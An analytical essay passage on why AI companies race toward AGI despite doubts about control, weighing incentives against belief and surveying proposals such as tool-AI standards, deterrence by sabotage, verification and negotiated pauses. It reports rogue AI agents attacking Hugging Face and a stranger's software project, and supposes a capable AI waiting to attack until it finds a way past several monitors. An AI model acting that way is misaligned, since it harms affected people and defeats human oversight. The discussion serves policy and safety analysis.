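Other people doubt that AGI is near. Tegmark's 2024 essay names the computer scientist Andrew Ng among those who expected it to take much longer than 15 years. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that leading figures were still arguing about the timing in January. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can compete hard today without any opinion on whether people could control it. The belief that AGI is far off has become harder to maintain since September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted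 GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". But OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than doing essentially all cognitive tasks.

A few people would welcome a future without human control. *The Hopium Wars* names Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that he has said has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't favor minds that run on brains over minds that run on chips. Tegmark also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable", although he could just as well have meant control by governments. Evidence that control will fail gives Sutton and Verdon no reason to stop. But they don't run any of the leading companies, and the race would go on without them.

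### Prizes that need control and prizes that don't

Tegmark's explanation and the incentive explanation overlap, because some incentives to race depend on believing that AI can be controlled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted by Axios). This argument about a rival also depends on control, because a Chinese lead is frightening in this way only if China could direct the AI it built. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" rests on the same assumption.

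Other rewards arrive well before anyone builds AGI. A company that releases the best model this spring gets customers right away, and its shares may rise the same day. These rewards don't depend on whether people could control a superintelligence in 2030. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so governments and savers also have much to lose from a slowdown now.

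Proof that AGI would be uncontrollable would remove the military incentive to race but leave the commercial one. Companies that accepted the proof would still want to sell ever better models, stopping just short of the point where they become dangerous. Since nobody knows where that point is, and each company would lose sales by stopping earlier than the others, companies might well go past it by accident.

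Even so, the two explanations make some different predictions.

| Situation | If belief in control sustains the race | If incentives sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| A company loses confidence in control | It slows down, alone if necessary | It asks for common limits and keeps going |
| Similar companies disagree about the danger | The more worried company is more careful | They behave much alike |
| A company can check that its rivals are slowing down | It slows down only if it is worried | It slows down too |

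The first prediction for belief needs a qualification. With the payoffs used earlier, a company whose estimated chance of control falls from 90% to 40% would no longer want to break a joint pause, but it would still race against a rival that won't stop. It would stop alone only if its estimate fell much further.

### The second half of 2026 as a test

The months after the attack on Hugging Face are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. People inside the companies became more alarmed, but rivals did not stop racing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in what is at stake. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

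Both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks after the attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some of its own training by the start of September. A company that cared only about its rivals would not have done this, so beliefs about control clearly had some effect.

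However, the effect was small. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after it disclosed the attack. In Gan's model of the race, losing two weeks worsens a company's odds against a rival by about 4%, which suggests that the pause did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Anthropic's delay in November was longer, but the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. These steps are modest given a warning that AI might take over the internet within a year. Amodei explains this by saying that most of what he wants requires coordination, which is what we would expect him to say if the incentive explanation were right.

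The leaders also wanted a slower race before they became alarmed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At Davos, six months before the attack, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that a slower pace would be better for the world. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. If these companies had stayed in the race because they believed all would be well, they should have been much less interested in slowing down before the summer.

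#### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's decision on 24 February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is more informative than the later pauses. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set out the protections Anthropic would need at each level of AI capability. Anthropic would pause if a model reached the next level before the protections were ready. That was close to a written commitment to act if it lost confidence.

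*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's main reason for the new policy was competition. If it paused while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company did not say that the danger had turned out to be smaller. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Firstpost. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report finding that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead with a model.

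This is strong evidence for incentives, but it is weaker than it looks because the old policy already let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections.

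Amodei said in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. This doesn't restore the promise in its 2023 policy to pause if the protections for a particular model weren't ready. A company could be years from knowing how to control its next model and still believe that somebody will work it out, so the new condition may never be met.

#### Readings that favour belief

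The companies may have slowed down only a little because they lost only a little confidence in control. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in tests than the one that attacked a stranger's software project, and outside evaluators agreed that the current risk of catastrophe was low. A leader who takes those results at face value could sincerely regard the summer's incidents as faults that engineers had since reduced. On this reading, the claim that racing depends on believing in control hasn't really been tested yet, because nobody who runs a leading company has said that control will probably fail, with disastrous results.

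Differences between the companies also suggest that belief plays a part. Anthropic has talked most about the danger, and it has done the most to let evaluators in and delay its own work. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was unimpressed by the warnings and opposed pacing. Both companies have the same American and Chinese rivals, so incentives alone don't easily explain the difference. But Anthropic also markets itself to customers and potential employees as the careful company, and it was at or near the front of the race in the autumn, which gave it slightly more room to wait.

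The year's events are therefore some evidence for the incentives explanation, but they don't settle the matter. As an illustration, suppose someone initially considered both explanations equally likely, and thinks that such small slowdowns were 90% likely if incentives dominate and 60% likely if belief does. That person should now give incentives a 60% chance. The third row of the table describes a better test. If companies could verify that their rivals were slowing down and raced anyway, incentives of this kind would no longer explain the racing.

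Government officials' beliefs about control could still matter more than those of AI company leaders, because only the government can stop every American company at once. Trump has that power, and he has also been the most dismissive in public. If he came to believe that a superintelligence could not be controlled, he would still share Bessent's worry about China, but he would also have reason to think that China's leaders could not control one either and would not want one.

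### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a conclusion affects how a person weighs the evidence. Someone who wants to build AGI may, without noticing, accept a reassuring test result at once and look hard for flaws in an alarming one. If this is common among AI developers, their belief in control is sincere but partly a product of their incentives, and new evidence will change it less than it should.

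Amodei himself described the temptation in an essay published in January, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises his worry that trillions of dollars a year will tempt company leaders to play down risks and hide warning signs. A person can also have generous reasons to hope that going ahead is safe. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade.

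Organisations can reason this way too. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause. That gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which Anthropic cited as another reason for changing the policy. A company facing such consequences has a motive to find that its models fall just short of the threshold. Removing the consequences may make it more honest, but then admitting danger no longer slows anything down.

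Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, grants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that vaguer and more flexible rules leave more room for motivated reasoning, and calls the worry "fair as far as it goes". He argues that people should judge each change on its merits instead of treating every revision as a betrayal, since companies would otherwise be stuck with bad policies. That is reasonable, but under the new policy Anthropic still does most of the judging itself.

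A company can also become more confident in its ability to control AI without anybody reasoning badly, because the doubters leave. Umoh applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice" to AI companies, where worried employees can leave or stay and argue. Suppose five of a company's ten senior researchers put the chance of control at 90% and the other five put it at 30%. The average is 60%. If three of the doubters resign, the average rises to 73%, although nobody has changed their mind. Jacob Coxon's resignation helped set off a public debate, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer person who thought it should not be racing.

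#### The critics' own incentives

People who warn about AI have incentives too. Tegmark's organisation campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known pessimists, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Safety researchers get more money and attention when the danger looks large, and someone who has predicted disaster for 20 years would find it painful to be wrong.

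Tegmark replies that academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio don't have a company's reason to exaggerate, and that whistleblowers have risked valuable stock options by speaking out. Taking that risk is good evidence that the whistleblowers are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Knowing who gains from a claim can help in deciding whether it needs an outside check, but nobody can use it to estimate the chance of losing control. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the bad arguments that AI models gave before attacking a stranger and found that all of the errors favoured going ahead. Evaluators could look for the same pattern in a company's risk assessments over several years. If the mistakes nearly always made a release look safer than it was, the pattern would be unlikely to be chance.

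### Trusting oneself and distrusting everyone else

The belief that AI would be less dangerous in one's own hands than in a rival's especially needs that kind of check, because it keeps people racing even as they become more afraid. This belief is behind Tan's Saviour's Trap. Soares described it when he said that company leaders sound like people who "think they can do a little bit better than the next guy".

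Bad news about AI can make this motive stronger. Suppose a company thinks it would have a 90% chance of keeping AGI under control and its rival would have an 80% chance, and it expects the rival to build AGI if it doesn't. Building AGI first then raises the chance that AGI stays under control by 10 percentage points. Now suppose an alarming incident lowers the company's estimates to 70% for itself and 40% for the rival. The company is less confident that it can control AGI, but building it first now raises the chance of control by 30 points.

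An incident at a rival is especially likely to have this effect because it is easy to blame on the rival's carelessness. Amodei resisted that explanation after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's own incidents should have made it harder to feel superior.

The same belief helped to create several of the companies in the race, as people who distrusted the leading developers founded new ones. Musk says he helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had a near-monopoly on AI. Amodei co-founded Anthropic out of a similar distrust of OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI. Musk told The Guardian that he feared the race but would "rather be a participant than a bystander", and he admitted to The Economist that his earlier efforts had unintentionally sped up AI.

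Soares finds some hope in this. If the leaders are racing only because they think the race will happen anyway, then none of them really wants it, and they might stop if the rest of the world noticed. That seems right about leaders who would gladly stop if everyone else did, but less so about Musk, who says he might not press the stop button, or about a leader who has come to enjoy being the responsible one.

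Tegmark says the racers are wrong to think they can control AGI. He may be right, but researchers might need years to establish it. The belief that one's own company is the safest is much easier to refute for most of the people who hold it. If the leaders of five companies each think their own is the most likely to keep control, at least four of them are mistaken. Evaluators with equal access to all five companies might be able to tell the leaders which four, but learning this could also give the fifth a better reason to race.

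## What could replace racing

Evidence that AGI will be uncontrollable might not end the race, because each party also worries about what its rivals will do. To address that worry, Tegmark proposes that each country regulate AI at home for its own good. Others propose that governments threaten to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance, or that they negotiate an international slowdown that each side can verify.

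### Tool AI under national standards

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the protein research that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He wants countries to develop such tools at full speed. He thinks they can deliver almost everything people now want from AI, so he believes people would lose little by waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

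Governments would set safety standards for AI like those for medicines and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous products. A company could not deploy AGI until it had shown that people could control it. Tegmark would also apply the standards to development, as governments already do for experiments that could start a pandemic. Rules that covered only sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

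Tegmark expects AI standards to develop as medicine regulations did. Countries regulated medicines to protect their own citizens, and their regulators later aligned some of their rules, which made exporting easier. Once AI standards had developed in this way, he thinks the United States and China could together press other countries to adopt them. The plan's best feature is that a government can start without a treaty. It would also reward companies for solving the control problem, since they could not sell AGI until they had.

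The comparison with medicines is imperfect, because banning AGI at home leaves a country exposed to an AGI built abroad, whereas banning a dangerous drug protects its citizens even if its neighbours go on selling it. Self-interest therefore gives a country a good reason to regulate ordinary AI tools, but a weaker reason to give up AGI unilaterally.

#### Putting a number on safety

If regulators accepted Tegmark's demand for a numerical guarantee, they might allow AGI one failure in a million years, the limit he cites for nuclear reactors. To be 95% confident from experience alone that AGI met this limit, they would need about three million years of operation without a failure. The world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 years combined, so engineers calculate a reactor's risk of failure from the failure rates of its parts. If three pumps each fail to start once in a thousand attempts,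 and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion attempts.

This method would be hard to apply to AGI. Three monitors that each miss one attack in a thousand might all miss the same one, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. A capable AI system might also wait to attack until it had found a way past all three monitors, whereas a pump doesn't choose when to fail. Nobody knows how to produce the number Tegmark asks for, so in practice his standard would ban AGI until somebody worked that out.

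#### Where a tool ends

A system that only predicts protein shapes is clearly a tool. The models companies now sell are harder to classify, because the same model can answer a question in a chat window or work on a task for days with internet access. Tegmark's definition does not settle such cases, because developers and their critics disagree about whether people can control these systems.

Regulators would need something easier to measure. They could limit how long a model works without a person's approval, but customers pay for agents because they don't want to approve every step. They could also limit the computing power used to train general models and exempt narrow systems. A strict enough limit would block the most capable models, but it would also block some harmless ones and miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

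### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the fear that leads countries to race. A rival that builds a superintelligence would either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and could then dominate everyone else. Both outcomes give a threatened state a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

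The threatened state would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and later openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to prevent. Above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, giving a rival time to sabotage it.

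The strongest argument for MAIM is that it works whatever governments believe about control. A government that expects its rival to control a superintelligence has as much reason to sabotage the project as one that expects the rival to lose control. In the earlier payoff table with a 90% chance of control, a party gets 60 by keeping a mutual pause and 90 by breaking it. If its rival can successfully sabotage the project with probability d, and sabotage leaves the party with 40, breaking the pause is worth 90 − 50d. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the party if d is above 60%.

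#### Detection, red lines and escalation

A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, because one undiscovered flaw in a phone or a messaging program could expose most companies' work. But spies can raise false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in any year, and spies report 90% of bids but also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of the alarms would be real. American analysts once overestimated Soviet missile strength many times over, and under MAIM a mistake like that could lead to an attack.

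It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they think would probably end in a loss of control if a country pursued it at full speed. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. But AI research is being automated gradually, which makes the trigger much less clear than a missile launch. Anthropic already improves its models on some tasks at about twice the old pace, and there is no obvious point between a twofold and a tenfold speed-up at which an ordinary company becomes a threat to another country's survival.

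Small attacks might achieve little. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so a saboteur who ruined one company's training run would barely delay the country. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to hit several companies at once, which the United States would be more likely to treat as an act of war. Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but engineers who mistake it for a software fault will try again. Corrupted training data might make the next model harder to control.

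Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat of attack as one of the main dangers of racing. Whether it prevents war or starts one depends largely on whether governments understand one another's limits. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to state in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They reject a voluntary moratorium because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. But their own plan also works much better with verification, and a state that already admits inspectors has accepted much of what an agreement would require.

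### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) outline a possible agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

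The draft limits training by counting the arithmetic operations that go into a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

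The limits would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. They therefore want to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without a ban, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually people's home computers.

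Scher and colleagues say the agreement would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also give governments new powers to abuse. They answer that on the present course one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater concentration of power.

### What inspectors could check

An inspector has to confirm that declared computers are doing what their owners say and that nobody is hiding other computers. Computing power is the best place to start, and it is much easier to monitor than research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier AI needs a great deal of computing power and that the equipment is bulky enough to detect.

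| What to verify | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track new ones from the factory; trace old ones through sales records and inspections | Finding chips that companies have already sold |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Developers can spread training over many ordinary-looking sites |
| Training runs | Record data traffic and repeat samples of the work | Inspectors need access and new equipment |
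| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | An idea leaves little physical evidence |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a chip could help report its location by measuring the delay of signals from several known places. This would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, but a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location.

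Inspectors could check how a data centre uses its chips by attaching devices to its network cables to copy the traffic. The owner would declare which model was running, and inspectors would repeat a random sample of the work on an isolated computer to see whether the results matched. If 1% of the recorded work were false, a sample of 300 pieces would include at least one false piece about 95% of the time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which neither country has to trust the other's chips, but guards and inspectors still have to make sure that nobody bypasses the recording devices.

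*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. With serious effort, they could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years. They would need to install special-purpose equipment there and set up another data centre that both sides had verified. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for competing verification designs and for independent teams that try to defeat them and publish the results, including the failures.

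A few years may be too long to wait if AI research keeps accelerating. Until better equipment is ready, a complete stop would be easier to check than a limit on the pace of research. An idle data centre uses little electricity, but one that spends a quarter of its computing on research looks much like one that spends half. A pause on training that still let companies serve customers would be harder to check than a complete stop but easier than a limit on pace.

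A halt has become harder to verify since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. They wanted development to stop before companies trained AI that could automate much of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to check how people used existing models as well as whether they trained new ones. Companies are now using AI to speed up that research, so limits on training alone would leave a large gap.

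Amodei's embedded evaluators could help close it. Like the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, they could talk to researchers and see how a company trains and uses its models. That works for American companies that agree to it, but persuading Beijing to admit American evaluators, or Washington to admit Chinese ones, would be much harder. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both countries could do this before agreeing on any limit.

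### Pause, negotiate, resume

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to act before an agreement exists. In December 2026, Lifland proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

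The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes the agreement the group prefers, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing power and all new training stops. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models but keep the weights secret, so that terrorists or hidden projects can't simply copy them. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and no company gains much by hurrying, because its rivals soon learn what it has learned.

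The AI Futures Project uses the name "Plan S" for a long and complete halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose. It expects even a well-run Plan S to collapse within about a decade and start another race. It would rather use the years of cooperation to build more capable models carefully and have them help with alignment. That is better only if the agreement is likely to be short-lived and the stronger models make safety research easier without creating too much danger themselves. In the discussion under its announcement of the scenario, the AI Futures Project accepted that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

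### Would a slowdown at home be enough?

Amodei wants to slow American companies by law, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because a pause would postpone AI's great benefits.

His main disagreement with Lifland is over how long it will take to make AI safe. Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development spread over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". A six-month lead over China would cover a quarter to half of the one or two years that Amodei wants, but only 5% of a decade. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which estimate is right.

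They also disagree about what to limit. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models, but expects disputes over almost every decision because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

An American pause could make negotiations easier. Chinese critics suspect that calls for restraint are a way to hold China back, and they would have a reason to reconsider if the United States stopped its own companies first. But the pause would use up the American lead. If talks failed after six months, little or none of it might be left for the slow, careful resumption that Lifland recommends. A three-month deadline would save about half the lead, but Chinese negotiators could then wait for the deadline to pass.

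Amodei's plan uses up the same lead if it slows American companies substantially, and it does less to persuade China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy, while a loss of control would endanger both members and non-members. A domestic slowdown is still worth having because even a few months of safety work might prevent a failure, but it can only be a start if Lifland is right about the time required.

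Some critics think both proposals are too reluctant to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed that to 85 after reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. He wants to stop the car altogether. Stopping is the right response if a catastrophe may be close and nobody can see it coming, but American developers who stop still have to worry about Chinese developers.

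### If an agreement fails

The most serious objection to any pact is that careful countries will obey it while careless ones cheat. If a secret project succeeds, the pact will have given the lead to the country least likely to use it safely.

One reply is that a cheater would have far less computing power. A training run that takes three months on all of a company's chips would take five years on a twentieth of them. If inspectors discovered the project early, the other countries could resume their own work or try to stop the cheater. Scher and colleagues propose starting with sanctions and, if those fail, disrupting the project by other means, so their agreement also ultimately relies on the threat of sabotage.

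This reply is weaker if the cheater already has a very capable model. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only two months would normally separate AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from superintelligence, so inspectors might have no time to respond. Better algorithms would also let a secret project use fewer chips, and if a highly efficient method became known, the American and Chinese governments could both use it in secret.

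Another problem with Plan A is that it lets countries build more data centres during the slowdown. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares these data centres to flammable structures that people build while holding back a fire. If the agreement broke down, a cheater could use all that computing power at once, along with any powerful techniques that companies had published but regulators had banned. The next race could be much faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

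The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the other side's forces could quickly reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival seize them. This might work if both governments were willing to destroy extremely expensive equipment, but it would leave the dangerous knowledge intact. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that the scenario includes no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction.

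A pact can be worth signing even if it may fail. Suppose people would have a 90% chance of keeping control if it held, but only 20% if it failed and the least careful party won. If their chance in the present race is 50%, the pact is better as long as it is more than about 43% likely to hold. If their chance is 80%, the pact has to be more than about 86% likely to hold. Two governments could therefore agree about how reliable the inspectors were and still disagree about whether to sign, because one was more confident than the other that the race would end well.
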